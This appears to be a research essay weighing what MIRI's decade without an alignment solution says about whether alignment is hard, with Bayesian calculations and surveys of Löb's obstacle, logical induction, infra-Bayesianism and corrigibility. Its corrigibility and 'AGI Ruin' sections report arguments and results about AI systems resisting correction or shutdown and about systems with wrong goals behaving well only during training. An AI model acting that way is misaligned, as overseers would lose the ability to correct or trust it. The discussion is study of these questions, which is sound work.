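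The team's other project was Market Split, the puzzle of finding a list of zeros and ones that satisfies several equations at once. A solver can write the puzzle in many equivalent forms. In a test with 90 variables, searching a typical form took about 4,000 times as much work as searching the best one. Short searches solved a smaller puzzle in 8 of 114 forms and a larger one in none of 27.

Zero successes in 27 attempts does not establish a limit. If the larger puzzle had the same 7% success rate as the smaller one, the chance of 27 straight failures would be 14%, and at a 2% success rate it would be 58%. The worker later revised its interpretation of this result. In a separate episode, it took a small comparison of settings as evidence of a general limit, withdrew the claim when challenged and built a stronger solver. Over ten sets of runs, the final version of that solver found the first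 reported solutions on ordinary processors to 18 of 33 open puzzles.

These stories come from two successful projects with one human researcher, and the team selected them afterwards, so they don't show how often persisting with a failed approach wastes time. In some cases the worker was right to give up, as when a standard program solved a proposed new type of network in under seven seconds. Verma and colleagues also cite TraceML, a study in which two AI agent systems rarely returned to approaches they had set aside.

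The worker could return to its abandoned method because the code and measurements were still in the project's files. Outside researchers can't do the same with MIRI's 2017 programme while MIRI keeps the details private.

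## Adding evidence other than the missing solution

MIRI did publish much of its other mathematics, and researchers elsewhere have extended some of it. Those results are a second source of evidence. Hardness, immaturity and misdirection all make a decade without a solution nearly certain, so the missing solution leaves their relative odds unchanged. But we would expect different partial results, proofs and dead ends from each explanation.

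### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Hardness | Immaturity | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results | Few, or only on side questions | Better concepts, but no method yet | Good theorems that don't carry over to real AI |
| Impossibility proofs | Proofs that rule out more and more kinds of solution | Few, because nobody can state the problem exactly | Proofs that rule out the group's own methods but not others |
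| Return to the same obstacle | People with different assumptions all get stuck there | The obstacle partly gives way as new concepts arrive | Only people who share the assumption meet it |
| Use by outsiders | Little | Other fields take up the concepts | Little, or for purposes unrelated to alignment |

These are only tendencies, since a hard problem can have easy parts and a group with a mistaken assumption can still prove useful theorems. The lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence against hardness if nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to prove anything about it.

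### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Self-trust is one of the oldest problems in the record. An AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor needs some grounds to trust the new version's reasoning. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some condition. Such an agent can't check every proof its successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

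The notation □φ means "there is a proof of the statement φ". To fully trust a successor that uses the same axioms, the agent has to prove □φ → φ for every φ. Löb's theorem, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, makes this impossible for any consistent agent. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, states the theorem for standard arithmetic: if the axioms prove □φ → φ, they also prove φ. An agent that could prove the implication for every φ could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent agent can fully trust only a successor with weaker axioms, which in turn can trust only a successor with even weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this the Löbian obstacle.

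Researchers have found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes how to handle a successor that may only think and report proofs, but finds the problem much harder if the successor may act. Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, replaces proof with degrees of confidence, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits it with avoiding Gödelian obstacles of this kind. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief and proposed two new ones that avoid it.

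Even so, people have kept working on the problem. LessWrong's index page *Tiling Agents* lists posts from 2013 to 2024, including one called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". ("Tiling" means that each agent approves a successor like itself, as one tile follows another.) An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows what one recent attempt still lacks. The agent has to know what its future self will choose. Any error in that knowledge passes directly into the final guarantee, so the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

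The obstacle has changed since 2013, so the lack of a solution after more than a decade looks more like a sign of immature theory than of a hard problem. At first nobody could describe an agent that trusted its own future reasoning at all. Now the open questions are mainly about an agent that trusts its future decisions.

MIRI's theorists may have been working on the wrong problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research by the former MIRI researcher Abram Demski, asked whether theorists could assume that the top level of an AI's learning algorithm stays fixed. Such an AI might still become very powerful, and it might be easier to prove things about. If so, alignment may not require a solution to the Löbian obstacle, and the years spent on it are little evidence of how hard alignment is. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had already objected in 2014 that AI's recent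 successes came from statistical learning, not logic. That criticism deserves more weight than it would if made today, because it came early in MIRI's decade.

Löb's theorem also led to a positive result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so the axioms prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove φ, so both programs cooperate. Yudkowsky and Christiano were among those who devised the proof, and Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked such arguments by computer. Nobody has a practical bound on how long the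 programs must search for their proofs. Some researchers prefer programs that simulate each other, which they consider more robust.

### Corrigibility after 2015

The failed shutdown-button designs belong to a line of work set out in a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites that paper for the point that nobody knows how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction.

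Others have proved positive results under stronger assumptions. As *The Veto Variable* recounts, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI unsure of its own goal will defer to people if its uncertainty is well calibrated and it treats their interventions as reasonably rational signs of what they want. Carey then showed that such an AI may still resist correction if it starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality.

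*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes further by giving a procedure that turns any goal of a certain "basic" type into one that is corrigible under the paper's definition. If another condition holds, an optimal policy for the original goal is easy to adapt into an optimal policy for the new one. The theorem also covers agents that see only part of their environment, as long as they can see their goal completely.

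If this definition captures what MIRI wanted, at least part of the missing formula has been found, and difficulty becomes a weaker explanation for the decade's failure to find it. Yudkowsky would probably object that writing down a suitable goal doesn't tell anyone how to train a system that has it. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also says that nobody yet knows how to design agents that accept correction from legitimate authorities and refuse to be misused.

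None of these works proves that corrigibility is impossible. Christiano has argued that a partly corrigible AI would tend to correct its own remaining faults, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. *The Veto Variable* reports no known result that settles the matter.

### Logical induction and one worked update

Logical induction is probably the strongest partial result of the decade. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

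"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm that meets this requirement and proves that many desirable properties follow from it. A reasoner using the algorithm learns to give a 10% chance to each possible value of a distant digit of pi, if there is no quick way to predict the digit. It often recognises mathematical patterns long before it can prove them, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

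Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, doesn't select which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to show its good properties. A later version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that it is unclear how well such a reasoner handles "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if some false mathematical claim were true. An agent that can predict its own choice may need this kind of reasoning to compare that choice with the alternatives.

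The inputs in this example are all invented. Suppose a result this good had a probability of 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.5 if it is merely immature. Finding it then multiplies the odds of hardness against immaturity by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The full calculation starts from the earlier ceiling, where the failure has eliminated the ready hypothesis and left hardness at 25%. Immaturity then has 45% and misdirection 30%, and the result has a probability of 0.5 under misdirection too.

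| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 12% |
| Immaturity | 45% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 53% |
| Misdirection | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 35% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.425. One partial success halves the probability that the problem is hard, a larger change than many of the updates from the failure.

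Yudkowsky could dispute the 0.2. In his view, the main difficulty is getting a powerful system right on the first critical try, which a theory of mathematical uncertainty barely addresses. Theorists could succeed at side questions even if that problem were hard, so he might put the probability at 0.5 under hardness as well. Belief in hardness would then stay at 25%.

TurnTrout might dispute the 0.5 for misdirection, since excellent mathematicians working from the wrong assumptions seem quite likely to prove elegant theorems about idealised reasoners. Raising it to 0.8 makes misdirection the most probable explanation, at 47%, and lowers hardness to 10%.

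Surprise alone doesn't change the update, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they were 0.02 and 0.05 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, the ratio would still be 0.4. MIRI's staff might say that the result was more surprising than any of these probabilities imply. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but writes in a personal capacity, listed hopeful considerations in *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021). When a reader asked which of MIRI's results other researchers had thought impossible, he named logical induction, the Löbian argument for cooperation, a result about reflection in higher-order logic, and functional decision theory.

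Another reader asked how many of the four results interested anyone outside MIRI. Levine's survey is a partial answer, because it explains two of them to working mathematicians as a good place to start. It is weaker evidence than use of the results by people with no interest in AI safety, whom the survey is meant to recruit.

### From frameworks to algorithms

Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, MIRI's main public results of 2020, were mostly new ways of describing agents. MIRI said the work on Cartesian frames focused on finding versions of the concepts of subagent and time order that still make sense when they hold only approximately. MIRI left much of the further development to the rest of the field.

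Infra-Bayesianism has since produced working algorithms, though only for small problems. Its hypotheses describe parts of the world and leave the rest open, and an agent using them chooses the action with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work as mostly theoretical and its own learning agent as the first proof of concept. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In one such problem, it performed better in the worst case than standard learning agents.

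The infra-Bayesian agent also did better than the standard agents on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, which is the choice that pays best.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak proved in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that such learning is fast in one case. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In their version, the learner is given a set of hypotheses, one of which is true, but even the true hypothesis only limits what an adversary may do. The learner's regret is the gap between its total reward and the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis.

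Their method keeps this regret to roughly √T over T rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 units after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 a round. After a million rounds, the average falls to 0.001. The method needs the payoffs and constraints to be linear. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check.

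Kosoy and Pathak call this a small step towards alignment. They also describe an old open problem. Two learners playing against each other need strategies good enough to beat a whole class of opponents, but those strategies may fall outside the class each learner considers possible. Nobody has found a general and natural class that avoids this.

The six years from framework to working agent look more like slow progress than a dead end, which favours immaturity as the explanation. But Kosoy helped invent infra-Bayesianism, and Aryal and colleagues place their own work within agent foundations, so neither paper is good evidence that outsiders find the framework useful.

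Levine describes newer work on whether people could understand an AI's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" gives conditions under which two minds that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under many changes to its environment, and we know its goal, we can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its behaviour alone. If we don't know the goal, we can't recover both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. This impossibility result applies to alignment methods that rely only on observing a system's behaviour.

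### Comparison with P versus NP

Computer scientists have better reasons to think P versus NP is hard than the fact that it has been open for decades. Finding a fast method for the hardest problems in NP and proving that none exists are two separate difficulties.

Most experts think these problems have no fast method. They come from scheduling, logic, chip design and many other fields, and a fast method for any one of thousands of them would give a fast method for all the rest. So people in separate industries and disciplines were all working on the same problem, often without knowing it, with different tools and plenty of money to gain. Their failures are much more independent than those of ten or twenty alignment theorists who read each other's work.

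The other difficulty is proving that no fast method exists, and mathematicians have proved barriers to doing so. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P versus NP cannot be settled by any argument that would still hold no matter which type of question computers could have answered instantly. This is because instant answers to some types of question make P equal to NP, while instant answers to others make them different. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich ruled out another broad class of proofs, assuming that certain kinds of cryptography are secure. By then some newer techniques had overcome the 1975 barrier, but in 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that these could not settle the question on their own either.

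Alignment theory has little of this.

| Evidence for P versus NP | Nearest equivalent in alignment theory |
|---|---|
| Thousands of problems proved equivalent | None; nobody has shown that solving corrigibility, say, would solve self-trust |
| Failures by separate communities | A few small groups with similar backgrounds |
| Proved barriers to whole classes of method | Löb's theorem for agents that rely on proof; the limits on inferring goals from behaviour; NP-hardness for some learning problems |

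The barriers in the last row are real but narrow. Löb's theorem blocks one kind of self-trust, and logical induction partly avoids this obstacle by using probabilities. If P and NP differ, the NP-hardness results rule out a fast method that works on every case of certain problems, but an AI might need only approximate answers to typical cases. Nobody has proved a barrier that covers most of the ways people might try to align a superintelligence.

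A barrier shows which methods to give up, so it can help a misdirected group change course, but it doesn't prove that a problem is beyond human ability. If alignment theorists proved that every method based on rewarding good behaviour must fail, that would be bad news for most of today's AI companies but useful to anyone looking for an alternative.

### Arguments that do not depend on the failure

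Some arguments for pessimism would be just as strong if MIRI had never existed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. He concluded that training a system on an exact objective does not necessarily produce a system that pursues it. He expected some readers to reply that gradient descent differs from evolution, but thought they gave too little weight to the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. His argument still relies on a single case, which is weak support for a general rule.

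He also argued that training corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than mistaken goals. False beliefs lead a system to make bad predictions, which training can penalise. But a system with the wrong goal may behave perfectly throughout training and go wrong only in a situation its makers never tested. Its abilities could carry over to new situations even though its good behaviour does not.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April 2023, is a shorter list that puts less emphasis on open technical problems. Its first claim is that an AI able to do science at all would probably far outperform people almost immediately.

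Arguments like these belong in the prior, and each should count only once. In *AGI Ruin*, for example, Yudkowsky argues directly that agents have reason to stop people switching them off, and he also cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility. Only the direct argument belongs in the prior, because the likelihood ratio already includes MIRI's failure.

Yudkowsky also advised readers to become pessimists early. Young scientists often start out hopeful and learn from experience how hard their problem is, and he thought anyone who can foresee this should adopt the later view now. Someone who follows this advice should update less when the work fails, because they already expected it to be hard.

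### Discouragement and the blank map

Intuitions that researchers form during failed work are harder to count as separate evidence. Some of MIRI's confidence that alignment is hard comes from working on corrigibility, so that confidence isn't independent of the failure to solve corrigibility.

Bensinger explained why such feelings can mislead. He compared an unfamiliar problem to a blank map. Such a problem can seem hopeless even when there is little evidence that it is. A person who thinks hard and finds no solution may feel that none exists. People are also bad at noticing which parts of the map are blank, and those parts may hold answers to questions they never thought to ask. He wrote this for friends in 2018. By the time he published it he was somewhat more pessimistic, and he warned that he had listed only reasons for hope.

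Failed attempts remain evidence until somebody has a solution. Bensinger went too far when he wrote that a single solution would make even ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant, because that is true only once somebody has the solution.

The blank map also helps with double counting. Suppose a tractable problem had a 50% chance of being solved, so that the failure alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that researchers end up discouraged in 90% of failures on intractable problems and 60% of failures on tractable ones, and never after a success. These numbers are again invented. Failure and discouragement together then have a ratio of

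0.9 / (0.5 × 0.6) = 3

which raises a 20% belief in intractability to 43%.

Treating failure and discouragement as separate evidence counts the failure twice, because nobody in the example becomes discouraged without failing first. Discouragement has a probability of 0.9 if the problem is intractable and 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, if it is tractable, so its ratio of 3 already includes the failure. Multiplying this by the ratio of 2 for failure gives 6, which wrongly raises belief to 60%. If Bensinger is right that a blank map feels hopeless whether or not the problem is tractable, the rate of discouragement after failure might be 90% in both cases. Discouragement would then add no evidence beyond the failure, and belief would rise only to 33%.

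In the same discussion, Bensinger said that MIRI had thought its attempt to find a more alignable kind of AI probably wouldn't succeed but was worth making. The failure alone therefore can't have surprised its researchers much, so any large loss of hope afterwards has to be based on what they learned while trying.

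## Combining priors and likelihoods

A full update needs a prior probability for each of the four hypotheses and a probability of failure under each. Failure was certain if the problem is hard and nearly certain if MIRI's approach was misdirected, so both likelihoods are set to 1 here. Under the immaturity hypothesis, the earlier model with four stages of missing concepts gives a 0.98 probability of failure.

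Under the ready hypothesis, failure depends on how long a team of MIRI's size would have needed on a sound approach. If that time averages L years and the hazard is constant, the chance that ten years were too few is

f = e^(−10/L)

which is 51% if L is 15 and 3.6% if L is 3. Any other curve with the same value at ten years would give the same update. "Hard" still means that human researchers cannot solve alignment within fifty years of 2013.

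### Three observers

The observers in this table are invented. A has mixed feelings about MIRI's approach, B trusts it but expects slow work, and C trusts it almost completely and expects a quick answer.

| | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: ready | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| Prior: misdirected | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Prior: immature | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Prior: hard | 15% | 20% | 20% |
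| Expected time if ready | 15 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| Chance of success in the decade | 20% | 34% | 75% |
| Belief in hardness after the failure | 19% | 30% | 81% |
| Ceiling on that belief | 25% | 67% | 91% |

For A, multiply each prior by the probability of failure under that hypothesis:

- Hard: 0.15 × 1 = 0.150
- Misdirected: 0.25 × 1 = 0.250
- Immature: 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196
- Ready: 0.40 × 0.513 = 0.205

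The products add up to 0.801, which is the probability A gave to failure before the work began. Belief in hardness is now 0.150 / 0.801, or 19%. Misdirection rises to 31% and immaturity to 24%, while readiness falls from 40% to 26%. If failure ruled out the ready hypothesis altogether, the last product would be zero, the total would be 0.596, and belief in hardness would reach its ceiling of 0.150 / 0.596, or 25%.

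B still considers the ready hypothesis the most probable explanation, at 55%. B expected the work to take 15 years on average, so ten years without success is not very surprising. C expected the work to take less time, so C's probability for the ready hypothesis falls from 78% to 11%.

As before, the final belief in hardness is the prior divided by the overall probability of failure. For C that is 0.20 / 0.248, or 81%. So we can check anyone's update against the chance of success they would have given MIRI at the start.

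### Which input matters most

A person's trust in the approach is the probability they assign to the ready hypothesis, given that the problem is tractable. It is 47% for A, 88% for B and 98% for C. The next table gives the belief in hardness after the failure, keeping the prior on hardness at 20% and dividing the tractable cases outside the ready hypothesis equally between misdirection and immaturity.

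| Trust in the approach | Expected time 3 years | 15 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| 90% | 66% | 31% | 23% |
| 99% | 85% | 33% | 23% |

Only the lower left corner contains large updates. Someone who expected the work to take 50 years ends at 23% or less, however much they trusted the approach, and someone with 10% trust in the approach ends at 22% or less, however quickly they expected a sound approach to succeed. MIRI's chance of success was roughly the trust multiplied by the chance of finishing in time, so it was low if either was low.

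The same thing happens when A borrows C's inputs one at a time. With only C's trust, expected speed, or prior on hardness, A's belief in hardness after the failure is about 25% instead of 19%. But if A takes both the trust and the speed and keeps the original 15% prior, the result is 75%.

Unlike trust and expected speed, the prior on hardness matters whatever values the other two take. If A had started at 50% instead of 15%, the final belief would be 57%. Changing only A's trust or only A's expected speed could not raise it above 26%. So for people like A, the prior matters most, and the failure changes it only slightly. C is the exception, because lowering C's prior to 15% still leaves a final belief of 75%, while changing only C's trust or only C's expected speed to match A's lowers it to 32%.

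### Expectations from before the failure

The expected time has to be the one a person held before learning the result. Suppose B decides in hindsight that the work was always going to take 50 years. Because B lengthened the expected time in response to the failure, the failure now seems less surprising, and B's belief in hardness rises from 20% to only 23%. With B's original estimate, it would rise to 30%.

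Critics can make the opposite mistake. A critic who shares B's priors but decides in 2024 that competent mathematicians should have finished in three years will arrive at 62%. Most of that large update comes from a standard that nobody set in 2013.

People may learn from the failure that the work is slower than they thought, but the calculation can include this possibility from the start. Suppose B had been unsure in advance and gave equal weight to 5 years and 50 years. The chance of failure if ready is then the average of 13.5% and 81.9%, or 48%, and belief in hardness rises to 32%. Within the ready hypothesis, the same calculation raises the probability of 50 years from 50% to 86%, so B doesn't need to adjust the estimate of speed by hand.

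An expectation also has to be compared only with results that came after it. Soares's hopeful "very possible" dates from 2018, when he had already seen about five years of results. It can be compared with later results, but using it to judge the whole decade would count the early years twice.

C gave MIRI a 75% chance of success and was wrong, which is also a reason to doubt C's ability to judge approaches. Suppose C had allowed a 20% chance of being a poor judge, and that if C was one, the ready hypothesis deserved only 8%, with misdirection and immaturity at 36% each. Failure is much more probable if C is a poor judge (92%) than if C is a good one (25%), so it raises the chance that C is a poor judge from 20% to 48%. Belief in hardness rises to 52%, well short of 81%. An enthusiast who becomes certain that the problem is intractable without asking whether the enthusiasm was misplaced has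 made only part of the update.

### What people said about MIRI's chances

Yudkowsky may have held views like C's in 2013. That year, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked why he and others gave MIRI a "medium" chance of success. In the discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky said success would most obviously mean building a Friendly AI, his term for an aligned one. He argued that hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and that people would expect progress if researchers were paid to study an ordinary mathematical problem.

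Another reader answered that being 80% of the way to a solution is no use if somebody else builds a dangerous AI first. When pressed on why he didn't think the odds were low, Yudkowsky wrote that "sometimes the impossible can be done" and that he did not know how to estimate the probability of that. He did not think Friendly AI was truly impossible. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, was more willing to use numbers. He thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but by less than ten percentage points.

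When the question came up again in a session that MIRI (2016) held on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares suggested that Yudkowsky had used "medium" to contrast lottery-like odds with odds worth planning around, such as 1% or 10%. Soares himself thought MIRI's odds of making the first AGI designs easy to align were not "stellar" but were higher than 1%. He guessed that humanity as a whole had a fairly low chance, with wide error bars.

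A 10% chance of success would again raise a 20% belief in hardness only to 22%, and a 1% chance would hardly change it. These translations are rough. The success Soares described also required AI developers to use the results before it was too late, so he may have thought the theory itself more likely to succeed. But he set no ten-year limit, and adding one would lower the figure. Public statements are also imperfect evidence of private belief, since an organisation asking for donations has reason to sound hopeful and its leaders have reason not to sound arrogant.

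### What they said about speed

The best record of how fast the work was expected to go is a question-and-answer session from June 2015, the month Soares became executive director. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) named "fully naturalized AIXI" as the most obvious target for the next five years. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that stands outside its environment. The naturalised version would describe an agent that is part of the world, and would explain how to build an aligned AI by brute force with unlimited computing power. Soares said that even with such power he wouldn't yet know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

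Soares declined to give a schedule because scientific progress is very hard to predict. He called five years for the brute-force theory "a pretty wildly optimistic timeline" and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one of the agenda's topics. If the expected time were three years, as C believes, the chance of finishing within five would be 81%. The chance would be 28% if the expected time were 15 years, and 10% if it were 50 years. "Wildly optimistic" fits the 50-year case best, and the theory would still have been only part of a usable solution.

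Other remarks in the session support more trust in the approach, or a lower prior on hardness. Soares thought that people are rather good at building theoretical foundations for a field when they try, citing Church and Turing on computing, Shannon on information and Kolmogorov on probability. He agreed that no single team was very likely to solve alignment, but concluded that donors should fund more teams. MIRI had three researchers at the time, with a fourth due in August.

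In the original research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called their problems "tractable", by which they meant concrete and open to immediate progress. A problem can meet that definition and still take a century to solve, so the word is not evidence of greater confidence. They thought the work would be useful whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred, and their introduction gives no date for finishing it.

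One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples comes from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since nothing in a position forces the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They did not offer the 114 years between the two essays as a forecast, but the example suggests that an answer could take much longer than three years.

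In 2016, progress was briefly faster than these expectations. Soares reported in that year's session that logical induction was serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five big problems he had hoped to make progress on within five years. Anyone who updated on that success would have become more hopeful in the middle of the decade, and would have needed a larger downward update by the end of it.

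### What they said about the approach

Some people also doubted the approach from the start. In an October 2013 conversation, published as a transcript by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky summarised the organisation's mission as "just go do it". He said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI would find people who could map out the theoretical problems and enough money to pay them. Three visitors had reservations. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether the work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for it, and whether safety really had to be built in from the ground up. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI containing opaque, statistically trained parts would necessarily be dangerous.

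None of the three had seen the approach fail, so hindsight can't explain their doubts. The same is true of a commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, who was sceptical that anyone could develop a useful theory of AI safety before advanced AI existed and thought the two would have to develop together. This view is an early version of the immaturity hypothesis.

MIRI's behaviour suggests less trust in its first approach than C has. In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that about half of the team's time would go to a new agenda on machine learning and the other half to the original one. MIRI renamed the original agenda "Agent Foundations" that month, partly to tell the two apart, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It described the variety of research directions within the new agenda as a hedge in case some of the problems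 proved unsolvable in practice. Soares attributed the split to the perspectives of new researchers and denied that it was a change of strategy. Even so, an organisation that was 98% sure of its first approach would have had little reason to spend half its time on another.

### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published the most careful outside estimate in 2017. He assessed highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's research agenda that aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. It includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and the study of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself.

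Dewey and others had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for this work. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about an AI whose reasoning nobody can describe. But he knew of no one who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or prevent a problem in it. He also thought good basic science would have won over more AI researchers. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the project's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. Their reviews were mostly unfavourable, though some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive.

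He saw a weakness in judging the work by its popularity, since he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it too had few advocates among professional philosophers. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, and considered whether they also explained the AI researchers' lack of interest. He gave that explanation limited weight, mainly because the technical advisers who knew the work well were also unconvinced.

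Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and little other alignment research took place. He then lowered the figure to about 10% because other methods might make the work unnecessary. The 10% suits a funding decision, but it would be the wrong input here, because a good chance that some other method will work is a reason to think alignment is tractable and doesn't make MIRI's approach any less sound.

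If we take the 20% as an upper limit on the ready hypothesis, and add an invented 20% prior on hardness and an expected time of 15 years, Dewey's belief in hardness would rise to 22%, with a ceiling of 25%. We inferred both figures from his credence, since he gave no forecast of when the work would mature. He had already seen four years of results by 2017, so his estimate is a better guide to what he should have learned from the later years than from the whole decade.

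His prior that the problem was hard may have been even lower. He had high credence that something in the general area of training AI to reason in ways people approve of would work, and he wrote that his views on this drew heavily on Christiano's.

In a public reply in 2017, Soares described the two ways he thought a safety-conscious team building AGI would be most likely to fail. One was that the team would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to work out how to align it in any reasonable time. Someone who held this view could not have been very surprised by a lack of solutions in 2020.

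### Where the disagreement lies

No one in this dispute has published probabilities for the four hypotheses. The numbers in the table below are guesses chosen to fit what the participants have said, and other guesses would fit too.

| Position | Ready | Misdirected | Immature | Hard | Expected time | Chance of success in the decade | Hardness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | 35% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 30 years | 10% | 45% |
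| Christiano | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 100 years | 2% | 20% |
| Foundations researchers who continue | 30% | 5% | 45% | 20% | 40 years | 8% | 22% |

For MIRI's leaders, the long expected time is based on what Soares said in 2015, and the 10% chance of success is at the top of the range he gave for "medium". Their low figure for misdirection is an inference from Dewey's account of their views. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on this kind of theory, and to know of no approach that could replace it. People who believe this would think it unlikely that another method would have worked.

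The 40% for hardness is the least certain entry. Soares's remarks about people's talent for foundations suggest a lower figure, and Yudkowsky's arguments in *AGI Ruin* suggest a higher one. But Yudkowsky published those arguments in 2022, when the failure could already have influenced how strongly he held them. If the leaders started at 20%, the failure alone would raise that only to 22%.

Christiano's argument that little effort has been made is consistent with a very long expected time for MIRI's team. His 40% for misdirection is more speculative. It is based on Soares's statement in the 2016 session that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct, principled theory of how it reasons. If alignment does not need such a theory, a group that treats it as essential may be working on the wrong problem. Christiano might instead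 think MIRI's approach is sound but slow. In that case, some of the 40% belongs under readiness, and his update is still tiny.

The main evidence of what continuing researchers such as Kosoy and Demski believe is the work they do. People who spend years turning a framework into algorithms for small problems presumably think the direction is right and the necessary concepts are still being developed. They are also a selected group, since those who lost faith in the approach have probably left.

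With these inputs, MIRI's leaders and Christiano were 20 percentage points apart on hardness before the decade began and are 24 points apart after it, so most of their disagreement comes from their priors. In 2016, four years before anyone at MIRI announced a failure, Soares said that he and Christiano both saw the question of principled theory as a central reason they worked on different projects. Arguing about the failure is therefore unlikely to settle their disagreement.

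Christiano and the continuing researchers have nearly the same belief in hardness, but they would spend money very differently because they disagree about how much to trust the approach. After the failure, he puts the probability of misdirection at about 41% and they put it at 5%. A decade without a solution changes neither figure much. Testing whether the theory helps with real systems would give better evidence about misdirection, as Dewey suggested when he called attempts to apply such descriptions very informative.

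The leaders' and the continuing researchers' inputs give similar chances of success for another ten years of work by a team of the same size. Given the failure so far, the ready hypothesis contributes an 8% chance of success on the leaders' inputs and 6% on the researchers'. The four-stage model gives a 13% chance of success in the second decade if the problem was immature, which brings the totals to 11% and 12%. So two people could disagree by a factor of two about whether alignment is hard and still give the next decade of theory almost the same chance. Whether to do the work would then depend on the deadline they expect and on what else they could do with those ten years.
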